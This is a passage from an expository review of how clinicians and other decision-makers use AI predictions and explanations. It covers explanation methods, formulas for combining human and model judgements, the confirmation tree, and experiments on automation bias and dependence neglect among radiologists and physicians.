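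In a study by Nicolson and colleagues, nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimated the age of fetuses from 65 ultrasound images. They worked first alone, then with a model's estimate, and finally with both the estimate and an explanation, with at least a day between rounds. The explanation matched parts of the image to parts of earlier images of fetuses whose age was known. The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimate, and to 14.3 when the explanation was added, though this second drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.6). The model's own average error was 9.4 days.

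The explanations seem to have affected the ten clinicians very differently. Six made smaller errors with explanations than with the estimate alone, two of them by 7.1 days. The other four made larger errors, by up to 4.6 days. The group's confidence still rose slightly. Nothing the researchers knew about the participants beforehand, such as their age or experience, predicted who would benefit.

This design is much weaker than Jabbour and colleagues'. Everyone went through the stages in the same order, so practice could account for some of the improvement, and ten people are too few to rule out a useful average benefit. Sonographers normally estimate gestational age by measuring the fetus, so the task was also unfamiliar. The study is better evidence that responses to explanations vary than that explanations don't work.

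Other studies have had mixed results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy on brain scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with a model's predictions. Adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, about 16%, as having a low risk of bias. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites two more encouraging studies. In one, radiologists did better with explanations that pointed to features of the image being read than with comparisons to typical examples. In the other, less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations.

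*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes a skin-diagnosis experiment in which explanations increased automation bias among lay people, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. Perhaps explanations have the most influence on people who can't easily judge the case themselves. Whether that influence helps or harms them would depend on whether the model is right.

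### An error somewhere nearby

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that when an explanation looks wrong to someone, it doesn't follow that the prediction is wrong, even if that person's intuition is sound. They say the conflict shows at most that the model makes an error somewhere near the case.

Their argument is easiest to see with a counterfactual explanation, which describes a similar person who would have received the opposite decision. A bank's model refuses a loan to a woman who earns £30,000 a year, and the explanation shows that it would have accepted her at £30,100. She objects that two applicants this similar should get the same answer. If she is right, the model is wrong about one of them. But perhaps its mistake would be accepting the applicant who earns £30,100, and it was right to refuse her.

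An explanation can also conflict with a belief about the direction of an effect. LIME, another popular method, fits a simple linear formula to the model's predictions for slightly altered versions of a patient's case. The formula might show that higher blood pressure lowers the predicted risk of a heart attack, when a doctor is sure it never should. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, if the formula fits closely enough, some of the model's probabilities for cases close to this patient's must be wrong. The patient's own probability may still be right. Even if it is 5% and should be 7%, a doctor who orders tests only above 10% would make the same decision.

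The argument holds for these cases, but not when a rule has no exceptions. Suppose "anyone with this much in savings should get the loan" were such a rule, and the woman met it. Refusing her would then be a mistake in her own case, not just in some similar case. However, the rule and the refusal would be enough to prove that, without any explanation of the model.

An error on a similar case can also be useful evidence, though it isn't proof. If the two loan applicants really do deserve the same answer, one of the decisions is wrong, which is a good reason to review the refusal. But the intuition that they deserve the same answer often fails close to a threshold. Even a perfect model with a 20% threshold will treat people with risks of 19.9% and 20.1% differently, so such a pair doesn't by itself show that anything is wrong.

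The pneumonia heatmaps involve another kind of intuition, about which facts are relevant. Freiesleben and colleagues mention this kind without analysing it, but they expect their conclusion to hold for it too, and here it seems to. A heatmap that highlights bone instead of lung gives a doctor good reason to stop trusting the prediction, but an 85-year-old patient may still have pneumonia. It therefore makes sense for the doctor to return to the diagnosis she would have made without the model rather than switch to the opposite of its answer.

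### When explanations contradict each other

A doctor might see a reassuring explanation only because of the method the developer chose to generate it. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 had seen different methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and towards approving it in another.

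The researchers then compared six methods, including SHAP and LIME, on a neural network that predicted whether COMPAS would rate a defendant high or low risk. In 10 of the 15 possible pairs, the two methods tended to rank the seven features in opposite orders for several defendants. On images, SHAP and LIME largely agreed about which regions mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but two methods that score individual pixels had a correlation of only 0.001.

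Two conflicting explanations can both be accurate, because the methods measure different things. Suppose a model adds one point of risk for each prior offence, up to ten. For a defendant with 15 prior offences, SHAP will give the number of prior offences a large value, because his record puts him far above the average defendant. A method that measures the effect of a small change will give it zero, because one more offence would make no difference. The SHAP value helps explain why his risk is high, while the zero shows that a small mistake in the count wouldn't matter.

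Few people choose between methods on these grounds. When researchers and engineers were shown conflicting explanations in a study by Krishna and colleagues, 86% of their responses showed that they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to choose.

### What a user can conclude

A doctor can use an explanation to see roughly which inputs affected a prediction, and then check whether they are correct. If the record lists a previous heart attack that belongs to another patient with the same name, she has found an error in this patient's data. The best way to see whether the error changed the prediction is to correct the record and run the model again. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend giving people the access to do this. They show that if correcting the facts reverses the decision, the original decision was wrong, provided the model's decision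 on the corrected facts is right.

She can also look for important facts missing from the list of inputs, such as the broken leg in Meehl's example. Freiesleben and colleagues call such facts "overruling evidence" and prove that, for an ideal predictor, more evidence never increases the expected number of errors. Their proof counts every error equally, so it works as stated only for a threshold of 50%. With other thresholds, extra evidence can increase the number of errors while reducing the total harm they cause. Doctors and judges are not ideal predictors. For example, the bail judges did worse than the algorithm. A missing fact is therefore a stronger reason to override the model if past cases show how much that fact changes the risk.

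The remaining ground that Freiesleben and colleagues give for reversing a decision is predictive multiplicity, in which equally good models disagree about the same case. If six of ten such models refuse a loan and four accept it, at least four must be wrong about this applicant. This is a weaker reason than a mistaken record, because the six refusals may all be correct. But a loan officer's own judgement of the applicant deserves more weight than it would if all ten models had agreed.

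## Combining the two judgements by formula

If a doctor puts a patient's risk at 30% and a model predicts 40%, a formula can combine the two numbers into one estimate, so the doctor doesn't have to choose between them. The formula applies the same rule to every patient. The simplest formulas need no past data, while more elaborate ones use past cases to estimate how the doctor and the model each err and how often both make the same mistake.

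### Averages

If h is the human's probability and m the model's, the plain average is

(h + m) ÷ 2,

or 35% for this patient. It works best when both sides are about equally accurate and their errors tend to cancel out. When one side is more accurate, a weighted average makes more sense:

w × h + (1 − w) × m.

Choosing the weight w takes past cases with both judgements and the outcome. For estimates of a quantity, such as the age of a fetus, there is an exact answer. Let H and M be the typical sizes of the human's and the model's errors, and let ρ be the correlation between those errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. If neither side is consistently too high or too low, the weight with the smallest average squared error is

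w = (M² − ρHM) ÷ (H² + M² − 2ρHM).

The clinicians who estimated fetal age from ultrasound images were wrong by 23.5 days on average, and the model by 9.4. If these are the typical sizes of their errors and the errors are unrelated, the clinicians' estimates should get a weight of 14%, which would cut the typical error from 9.4 days to about 8.7. If the errors instead have a correlation of 0.4, the clinicians' estimates should get no weight. How much a judgement adds to the combination therefore depends on both its accuracy and how its errors relate to those of the other judgement. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, likewise says that a weak forecaster with unrelated errors can add more than a strong one who repeats what the others already know.

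An average of two probabilities cannot be higher than the higher one. That is reasonable if the doctor's estimate and the model's were based on the same evidence, but not if each was based on a different warning sign.

### Multiplying the odds

Suppose 10% of similar patients have the illness. Estimates of 30% and 40% are both well above this base rate, so each is based on evidence that this patient's risk is higher than usual. If the doctor's evidence is different from the model's, the patient's risk should be higher than either estimate.

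The calculation uses odds, the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no". The base rate of 10% gives odds of 1/9, the doctor's 30% gives 3/7, and the model's 40% gives 2/3. If the two sides have independent evidence,

combined odds = human's odds × model's odds ÷ base-rate odds.

The division is necessary because both estimates already include the base rate, which would otherwise count twice. Here the combined odds are 3/7 × 2/3 ÷ 1/9 = 18/7. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back into a probability of 18/25, or 72%.

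"Independent" here means that once we know whether a patient has the illness, knowing the doctor's estimate doesn't help to predict the model's. The two estimates will still often agree, because both are related to the illness.

Now suppose the doctor and the model both relied on the same blood test, and the model interprets it better. The doctor's 30% then adds nothing, and the best estimate is about 40%. If the hospital treats patients whose risk is above 50%, it should treat this patient in the first situation but not in the second, and it can't tell from the two numbers alone which situation it is in.

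Most real cases lie somewhere between. If some of the evidence is shared and the rest is independent, the base-rate odds in the formula give way to the odds that the shared evidence would justify by itself:

| Risk based on the shared evidence alone | Combined risk | Treat at a 50% threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (nothing shared beyond the base rate) | 72% | Yes |
| 20% | 53% | Yes |
| 25% | 46% | No |
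| 30% (the doctor has nothing else) | 40% | No |

The decision changes when the risk estimated from the shared evidence alone crosses about 22%. Someone who can't estimate that risk exactly may still be able to tell whether it is above or below 22%.

*Correlation neglect*, or *dependence neglect*, is the mistake of treating shared evidence as independent. Researchers have also found it in radiologists who use AI predictions. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) worked out mathematically how AI advice affects the decisions of a person who makes this mistake. If the person and the AI share little evidence, even a weak AI helps. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, and only a more accurate one improves them. With high overlap, the person should decide alone while the AI is weak, and the AI should decide alone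 once it is strong, so giving the person the AI's advice is never best. The paper also shows that if an AI keeps drawing on the same pool of sources, the overlap stays roughly constant as the AI improves, so a better model won't necessarily be more independent.

The odds formula also needs well-calibrated probabilities. If only 20% of the patients the doctor puts at 30% risk are ill, the combined estimate should be 60%, not 72%.

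### Models that echo the doctor

Shared evidence is easy to overlook when it reaches the model through the doctor's own actions. A doctor who suspects a heart attack orders a troponin test. A model trained on hospital records may have learned that patients with this order are more likely to have had a heart attack, so its prediction rises before the result is back. She may then take the high prediction as confirmation, although it partly reflects her own suspicion. If the result is normal, she may rule out a heart attack while the prediction stays high because of the order.

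Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, measured how much a model can learn from such traces. They used 42.9 million admissions to 973 hospitals. Their models received patients' demographic details, facts known at admission and the charges from the first day, which list the tests and drugs that staff ordered but not the test results or vital signs. They compared the models with published ones that used full medical records:

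| Outcome | AUC without results or vital signs | AUC with full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Stay of a week or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The simpler models had about 120 facts per patient and the full-record models about 217,000, according to *Behind the paper*, a post about the study.

This is good evidence that clinicians' actions contain a lot of predictive information. It is weaker evidence that the full-record models depend on those actions, since two models can reach similar accuracy using different information. The comparison also involved different hospitals, and demographic and admission details alone accounted for much of the simpler models' performance. A hospital can test its own model more directly by removing the current doctor's orders from the inputs and retraining it. If accuracy falls sharply, agreement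 between the original model and the doctor is only weak confirmation that they are right.

The model that found untested heart attack patients partly avoided this problem because it used only facts available at the start of the visit. Its predictions could not draw on the emergency doctor's orders, though past diagnoses may still have reflected earlier doctors' suspicions.

People's judgements can also depend on the AI's. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes AI as a new kind of social influence on forecasters, because many people privately consult the same source. If two doctors ask the same chatbot about a patient before giving their opinions, a formula that treats those opinions as independent may count the chatbot's answer twice.

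### Learning each side's errors

Many doctors give a yes-or-no answer, not a probability. Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, combine such answers with a model's probabilities by using a table of the human's past errors. For each possible truth j, the formula is

probability of j = e(j) × m(j) ÷ the sum of e(k) × m(k) over every possible truth k.

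Here m(j) is the model's calibrated probability for j, and e(j) is how often the human gives this particular answer when j is true.

The invented doctor who examined 200 patients said "healthy" for 7 of the 90 ill patients (8%) and 65 of the 110 healthy ones (59%). Suppose the model gives a patient an 80% risk and the doctor says "healthy". The two products are 0.08 × 0.8 for "ill" and 0.59 × 0.2 for "healthy", so the combined risk is about 34%. Of the doctor's 20 such patients, 5 were ill, or 25%. The formula overestimates the risk here because it assumes that the doctor's errors and the model's are independent among ill patients and among healthy ones, but it still leads to the right decision at a 50% threshold.

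Kerrigan and colleagues tested the method on two sets of images. On the easier set, people were wrong about 4.6% of the images, the models 6.1%, and the combination 2.9%. On the harder set, the figures were 10.0%, 11.1% and 6.6%. As few as ten images with known answers were enough to fit the formula, because the method starts by assuming that people are about as accurate as the model was in training, and uses a single number to correct the model's overconfidence. Without that correction, if a model is always nearly certain, the combination will almost always follow the model's prediction over the human's and will be little better than the model alone.

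A more elaborate method also learns how strongly the two sides' errors are related. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, asked 145 people to identify objects in 4,800 blurred or distorted images and to rate their confidence as low, medium or high. They fitted a Bayesian model, which treats everything unknown as a probability and updates it from the data. In this model, each side has a hidden score for every possible answer. The right answer has a higher average score, but noise can push a wrong one above it. If a and b measure how far the right answer stands out from the noise for the two partners, and ρ is the correlation between their noise, the strength of the pair is

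√[(a² + b² − 2ρab) ÷ (1 − ρ²)].

The estimated correlation was about 0.7 between two people but only about 0.4 between a person and an image classifier. If each person and the classifier has a strength of 1 alone, two people together have a strength of 1.08, while a person and a classifier have 1.20. With these correlations, a classifier is a better partner for a person than a second person is, as long as it has at least four-fifths of a person's strength. Steyvers and colleagues also found that a mixed pair beat both two people and two classifiers only when the classifier's accuracy relative to the person's was within a fairly narrow range.

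Asking people how sure they were also made the combined judgement more accurate. On the most distorted images, a combination of the two answers alone was right 63.6% of the time. Adding the human's confidence raised this to 68.6%, and adding the classifier's confidence and each side's typical errors raised it further to 74.8%.

The Bayesian model is slow to run and hard to extend to larger groups. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, replaced it with logistic regression, a standard way to predict a yes-or-no outcome. For a choice between A and B,

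log odds of A = c + u × (human's signed confidence) + v × (model's signed confidence).

Each side's confidence counts as positive if it chose A and negative if it chose B. The computer estimates c, u and v from past cases with known answers. It needs no separate estimate of the correlation, because two sides that often give the same judgement will get smaller weights.

The researchers tested this on 503 judgements by 171 neuroscientists, who had to tell the real summary of a study from one with altered results. Adding a human improved every team of language models, even though each model was more accurate than the humans. The regression also did better than the Bayesian model. Without the confidence ratings, adding a human no longer reliably helped. But the language models were from the Llama 2 family, released in 2023, and the researchers avoided models that were far better than the humans.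 The result is therefore weak evidence about whether adding a human would help teams of the much stronger models of 2026.

### Asking another person only when needed

A hospital with no past outcomes can't fit weights or error tables, but it can still combine yes-or-no answers. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, study a simple procedure:

1. A human and the model judge the case separately.
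2. If they agree, their answer is final.
3. If they disagree, another human judges the case, and that answer is final.

If the humans are right with probability h, the model with probability m, and all the judgements are independent, the first human and the model disagree with probability

d = h + m − 2hm.

The procedure's accuracy is then hm + hd, and it needs 1 + d human judgements per case on average. If humans are 80% accurate (h = 0.80) and the model is 85% accurate (m = 0.85), they disagree in 29% of cases (d = 0.29) and the final answer is right in 91%.

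Real judgements are rarely independent, and a case that divides one doctor and the model is likely to be hard for the next doctor too. The tree beats the model only if the tiebreaker is right in more of the disagreements than the model. In the invented set of 100 cases, the model was right in 15 of 25 disagreements. A tiebreaker would have to be right in more than 60% of those 25 cases, and an average accuracy of 80% doesn't guarantee that.

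Berger and colleagues applied the tree to existing judgements in six datasets, covering skin cancer, deepfake videos, world events and rearrest. The tree was 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three humans and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgements, but it was less accurate than the model alone in all six datasets.

Hospitals more often show the model's advice to one doctor, who then decides. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compared the tree with this arrangement in ten datasets, with more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. The tree was more accurate in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 points, and by about 4.5 points when they pooled the data. The difference came from how each method handled disagreements:

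| | Model right (21% of all cases) | Model wrong (13% of all cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Person who saw the advice was right in the end | 34% | 80% |
| Tiebreaker was right | 71% | 47% |

People who saw the advice mostly kept their own answer, which helped when the model was wrong but hurt in the more common case when it was right. Over all disagreements, these averages imply that the advised people were right about 52% of the time and the tiebreakers about 62%. The model was also right about 62% of the time. So the tree was much more accurate than advice, but on average about as accurate as following the model. A hospital might still prefer the tree, because at least one person has independently reached every final answer.

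The extra accuracy required extra work, because 20% to 49% of cases needed a tiebreaker. A fairer comparison would have given the people who received advice a colleague's opinion as well, in the same share of cases. Both studies assembled the trees afterwards from judgements that people had made separately. In a working hospital, a doctor called in only for disputed cases will know that the case is disputed, which may affect the answer.

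How well the tree performs depends on who breaks the tie. When the first person was among the least accurate third, the tree did 17 points better than AI advice if the tiebreaker came from the most accurate third, but a point worse if the tiebreaker came from the least accurate third. This suggests reserving senior doctors for the disputed cases, which are the minority.

### A model with no track record

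A new model may have no record on the task at hand. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when a person can still be certain of gaining from it. They assume that the person knows their own accuracy and can compare their estimates with the AI's, which is cheap, but doesn't know how closely the AI's estimates follow the truth. Two conditions together guarantee a gain:

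- The AI's estimates tend to be higher when the true value is higher, by at least some known amount.
- Among cases with the same true value, the AI's errors don't tend to go in the same direction as the person's.

The person can then start from their own estimate and adjust it a little whenever the AI's estimate is higher or lower than they would expect based on their own.

If the errors do tend to go in the same direction, a gain is guaranteed only when

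γ < δ × (variance of the human's errors ÷ variance of the human's estimates).

Here γ is the largest plausible covariance between the human's errors and the AI's, and δ is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI's estimates and the truth. If δ is 0.5 and errors make up 20% of the variance in the human's estimates, γ must be below 0.1. This limit is smaller for more accurate humans, so an expert can rule out being harmed only if the AI shares very few of the expert's errors. The expert may still gain when the condition fails, but can't be sure.

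Byun and Wilder then compared people's forecasts with those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. The correlation between the people's errors and the models' errors was 0.96 on questions about future events and 0.22 on the results of social science experiments. Some of the correlation on future events may be unavoidable, because when something happens that everyone thought unlikely, all the forecasters are wrong in the same direction, even if they reasoned independently. Byun and Wilder also tried prompts that told the models to correct likely human errors or argue against the obvious answer. The correlation became negative in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task.

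Even there, adding the AI's forecasts reduced the error only slightly, and far less than rescaling the human forecasts did. On the social science experiments, the best rescaling cut the human forecasts' average squared error from 0.0104 to 0.0052. Adding the AI's forecasts lowered it to 0.0051, or to 0.0049 with the prompt that made the correlation negative.

*Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (2021) gives an even stricter result. Suppose there are two possible truths and two possible actions, and the decision-maker knows how accurate each source is but not how the sources are related. Then no way of combining them has a better worst case than using the best source and ignoring the rest. This is a reason to be cautious with unfamiliar models, but it doesn't justify ignoring evidence that a particular doctor and model usually make different mistakes.

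### When formulas fail

With few past cases, the fitted numbers may be mostly noise. If the true correlation between the two sides' errors is 0.4, an estimate from 50 cases could easily be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6. For the fetal age estimates, the clinicians would get some weight at one end of that range and none at the other. A small sample may also have limited how well the COMPAS hybrids performed. A plain average needs no fitting, so it is a sensible starting point. A more complicated formula should replace it only after doing better on cases that weren't used to fit it.

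A formula also reflects the people and the model as they were when the data was collected. If doctors later start reading the prediction before making their own estimate, the two judgements will become more alike, and the old weights will count the same information twice. If the base rate of the illness rises from 10% to 20%, the odds formula combines estimates of 30% and 40% into 53% instead of 72%. Selective labels cause a related problem, because weights fitted only to tested patients may be wrong for the others.

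When one side is far better, combining the two can waste that advantage. In one of the ten datasets for the confirmation tree, people were right 51% of the time about whether a hotel review was fake, and the model was right 87% of the time. A tiebreaker was therefore close to a coin toss, and people did six percentage points better than the tree when they saw the model's answer and its accuracy. But a formula with one fixed weight for everybody can't make use of groups where the side that is weaker overall is the better judge, such as the patients over 80 in the first invented example.

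## How people weigh a model's advice

A formula sets in advance how much each judgement counts. In most hospitals and courts, though, the doctor or judge sees the model's prediction and decides case by case how far to adjust their own judgement towards it. Experiments suggest that doctors tend to adjust too little, and that wrong advice can still mislead them.

### Two meanings of automation bias

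Research on automation bias began with pilots. A pilot who relies on a warning system may miss an engine problem because no alarm went off (an error of omission) or shut down a healthy engine because of a false alarm (an error of commission). Doctors make the same errors when they miss a tumour that a model didn't mark, or order a biopsy of a harmless spot because the model marked it. In 1996 the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka attributed both errors to the habit of using automation as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information-seeking and processing" (quoted in Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*).

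Economists instead define automation bias as giving the prediction too much weight relative to one's own information, and automation neglect as giving it too little.

The two definitions can lead to different verdicts. Suppose a doctor who is right 80% of the time always follows a model that is right 95% of the time. In one case out of 20, she will miss something the model missed or act on its false alarm. The aviation researchers would count these as errors of omission and commission. But if she can't tell which cases those are, she is giving the model the right weight, and trusting it less would cause more mistakes.

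### An experiment with 227 radiologists

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) measured these weights in an experiment where 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays of 324 past patients at Stanford's hospitals. The radiologists saw the X-rays under four conditions: alone, with an AI model's predictions, with the patient's clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), or with both.

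The model, CheXpert, was trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays and gave a probability for each condition. It used only the image, so radiologists who had the clinical history knew something the model's predictions didn't reflect. Before starting, the radiologists were told how accurate the model was and looked at its predictions for 50 example patients. For each new patient, they gave their own probabilities on a slider and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

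Most of the radiologists saw each patient only once. But 33 of them, all in Vietnam, assessed the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between assessments of the same patient. Another 35 assessed 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. The estimates from these 68 radiologists show how the same person's estimate for the same patient changed with the advice.

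To score the answers, Agarwal and colleagues asked five experienced chest radiologists to judge every patient, and counted a finding as present if the average of their probability estimates was above 50%. Accuracy here therefore means agreement with a panel, which can make the same mistakes as the participants. The results held when the researchers kept only the cases on which the panel was clear, and when they replaced the panel with the other participants.

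The model had an AUC of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions reduced the average gap between their probabilities and the model's by 18.3%, but their answers were no more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history did bring their probabilities 4.0% closer to the panel's verdicts, though part of that gain may have come from the panel having read the same histories. Lack of effort probably doesn't explain why the AI didn't help, because offering some radiologists a $120 bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

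The average effect was zero because gains and losses cancelled out. Advice helped when the model predicted with high confidence that a finding was absent, and did harm when the model's probability was between about 20% and 60%. It also helped radiologists who had been unsure and harmed those who had been confident that nothing was wrong. Someone who used the predictions perfectly might gain little from the uncertain ones, but seeing them would not make that person do worse on average.

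### Underweighting advice and counting evidence twice

Agarwal and colleagues explain the losses with an equation for how a radiologist changes her mind. If q is her probability before the advice and p her probability after it, then

log [p ÷ (1 − p)] = b × log [P(a | present, s) ÷ P(a | absent, s)] + d × log [q ÷ (1 − q)].

The last term is the logarithm of her original odds, and d is the weight she gives it. The term after b measures the strength of the advice by comparing how often the model predicts a when the finding is present with how often it does so when the finding is absent. If the prediction is three times as common among patients with the finding, a perfect user, for whom b and d are both 1, triples her odds. Automation bias means that b is greater than d, and automation neglect means that b is less than d.

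The letter s stands for what the radiologist takes into account about her own evidence when she judges how strong the advice is. She and the model have looked at the same X-ray, so part of the prediction repeats what she already knows. A perfect user asks how often the model would make this prediction for patients who look the same to her, and so counts only what the prediction adds to her own evidence. Dependence neglect means leaving s empty, so that the radiologist judges the prediction as if she had never seen the X-ray.

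An invented patient illustrates the difference. About 10% of similar patients have the finding. The radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the probability at 30%. The model's prediction is 25%, which already takes the same shadow into account, and does so more accurately than her estimate. She has no other evidence, so the right answer is 25%. The median radiologist in the experiment thought a missed finding was twice as bad as a false alarm, and for someone with that view, follow-up is worthwhile when the probability is above 33%. In the table, d is always 1.

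| How she uses the advice | Her final estimate | Follow-up? |
|---|---|---|
| She doesn't see it | 30% | No |
| Perfectly | 25% | No |
| Automation neglect only (b = 0.26) | 29% | No |
| Dependence neglect only (b = 1) | 56% | Yes |
| Both (b = 0.26) | 36% | Yes |

Taken by itself, a prediction of 25% is a warning, because it is well above the usual 10%. But a radiologist who has already allowed for the shadow should lower her estimate slightly when she sees the prediction. Because of dependence neglect, she raises it instead and orders a follow-up that she would rightly have skipped without the AI.

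Automation neglect alone reduces the benefit of seeing the prediction but can't make her worse off on average. She moves her estimate in the right direction but not far enough, so whenever the advice changes her decision, she switches to the one a perfect user would make. Automation bias can make her worse off on average, because she can overshoot the right answer and cross the threshold when she shouldn't.

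In the equation that best fitted the radiologists' estimates, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88. The radiologists ignored the overlap, and two alternative equations that allowed for it fitted much worse. Their mistake was clearest when the model's probability was between 20% and 60%. Radiologists who saw such predictions raised their estimates on average, but a perfect user would have lowered them.

The researchers also sorted the readings by how ignoring the overlap would change the update. They measured error as the distance, from 0 to 100 points, between the radiologist's probability and the panel's verdict.

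| If she ignores the overlap, the full update is | Share of readings | Change in error with the AI | Change for a perfect user |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the right direction and not too large | 25.1% | −9.5 points | −20.8 points |
| In the right direction but too large | 52.4% | +3.2 points | −1.0 point |
| In the wrong direction | 22.5% | +4.2 points | −8.5 points |

The actual changes, weighted by their shares, come to +0.2 points, or almost zero. A perfect user's error would have fallen by about 7.7 points, roughly a third of the average error of 22.

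This is strong evidence that the radiologists misused the advice, since better information should not make a perfect user worse on any large group of cases. The evidence for how they misused it is weaker. Agarwal and colleagues had not registered the belief analysis in advance, and they had to infer what each radiologist had seen in an X-ray from the probabilities she gave without the AI. The estimate of b ranged from 0.25 to 0.53 depending on the equation, though it was always below d.

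A low b may also be partly sensible. Someone who suspects that the model's prediction overlaps with what she already knows, but can't tell how much, has good reason to discount it. For the invented patient, a radiologist who neglects dependence and gives the advice full weight estimates 56%, which is further from the truth than the 36% she reaches by underweighting it. Training that only persuades radiologists to trust the model more could therefore make some of their decisions worse. They also need to know which predictions add information they don't already have.

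The radiologists varied too, and 48% of them did better with the AI than without it. CheXpert dates from 2019 and gave only probabilities, so radiologists might give different weight to a stronger model that explains its predictions.

### When the advice is wrong

Large language models explain their suggestions, and physicians follow some of the wrong ones. Qazi and colleagues (2026), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers. They were free to consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The researchers randomly assigned half the physicians to receive the original suggestions and the other half to receive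 a set with errors planted in three of the six.

In *When you work with intelligent machines*, the physician Azra Bihorac (2026) describes one of the cases, a 55-year-old woman with drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and weakness that grew worse during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease that disrupts signals from nerves to muscles. The planted suggestion was amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which is fatal, and it cited an electrical muscle test that was not in the case.

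Physicians who saw the original suggestions averaged 84.9% on a score for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose suggestions included planted errors. The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases and the second group's in 76.1%. If the planted errors didn't affect the second group's accuracy on the three cases without them, those physicians still reached the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with them.

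People can underweight advice on average and still be misled like this, because even a small weight can change their decision when the model's prediction is close to 0% or 100%. Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of a finding at 20%, the base rate is 10%, and the model predicts 98%. If the two have independent evidence, her final estimate should be 99%. With the experiment's b of 0.26 and a d of 1, it is only 55%. This is severe automation neglect, but the advice still moves her past a threshold of 50%, so if the model is wrong about this patient, she will be wrong too.

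The lower scores in Qazi and colleagues' trial therefore don't prove that the physicians trusted ChatGPT too much. Nor do they show how much harm the wrong suggestions did, because the comparison group received correct suggestions and probably did better than it would have without AI. Jabbour and colleagues' biased models did lower clinicians' accuracy below its unaided level, but even that doesn't show whether the clinicians were too trusting.

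Suppose a physician is right about 75% of yes-or-no cases, an AI has been right about 90%, and their errors are unrelated. When they disagree, the AI is right three times as often as she is (0.9 × 0.25 = 22.5% of all cases, against 0.1 × 0.75 = 7.5%). Unless she has reason to think otherwise in a particular case, she should follow the AI whenever they disagree. If an experimenter then secretly makes the AI wrong in half the cases, her accuracy drops to 50%, below the 75% she would have managed alone, even though she weighed the advice correctly given what she knew. The size of the drop depends on how many errors the experimenter chooses to plant.

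Evidence of excessive trust has to show that people followed advice they had reason to doubt. The case of the woman with drooping eyelids comes closer to that, because the antibodies pointed to another disease and anyone who looked for the muscle test would have found it missing. The average scores don't show how many of the mistakes were of this kind.

Counting how often people follow advice doesn't measure excessive trust either. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2024) give the example of an AI that is right in seven cases out of ten and a person who follows seven of its recommendations and overrides three. All ten of her decisions are right if she overrides the AI's three mistakes, but only four are right if she overrides three of its correct answers. Her accuracy is the share of cases in which she follows correct advice plus the share in which she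 overrides wrong advice. A study has to report both shares to show whether she can tell correct advice from wrong. Otherwise, a design that only makes people follow advice more often will look like an improvement whenever the AI is usually right.

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Viñas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) gives better evidence of misplaced trust, because the physicians in the study could see from the results that the AI was wrong. In two experiments, they decided whether to give an invented treatment to a series of patients, and saw who recovered. An AI had classified each patient as more or less sensitive to the treatment, but the classification was meaningless. The treatment worked moderately well for both groups in the first experiment and did nothing for either in the second.

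The physicians gave the invented treatment more often to the patients labelled as sensitive, and judged it more effective for them. They failed to notice when the treatment did nothing. Believing the label was reasonable at first, since they knew nothing else about the treatment, but they were wrong to keep believing it as contrary evidence built up.

Following the label may have made the evidence harder to interpret. Suppose 70% of patients recover whether or not a physician treats them. She treats 40 of the 50 "sensitive" patients, of whom 28 recover, and 20 of the 50 others, of whom 14 recover. Anyone who remembers mainly the treated patients who recovered will conclude that the label was right. To find the error, she has to compare treated with untreated patients within each group, where the recovery rate is 70% either way. Viñas and colleagues had found the same weakness in the general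 public, and attributed it to people not considering all the evidence when they judge causes.

### Does it help to judge first?

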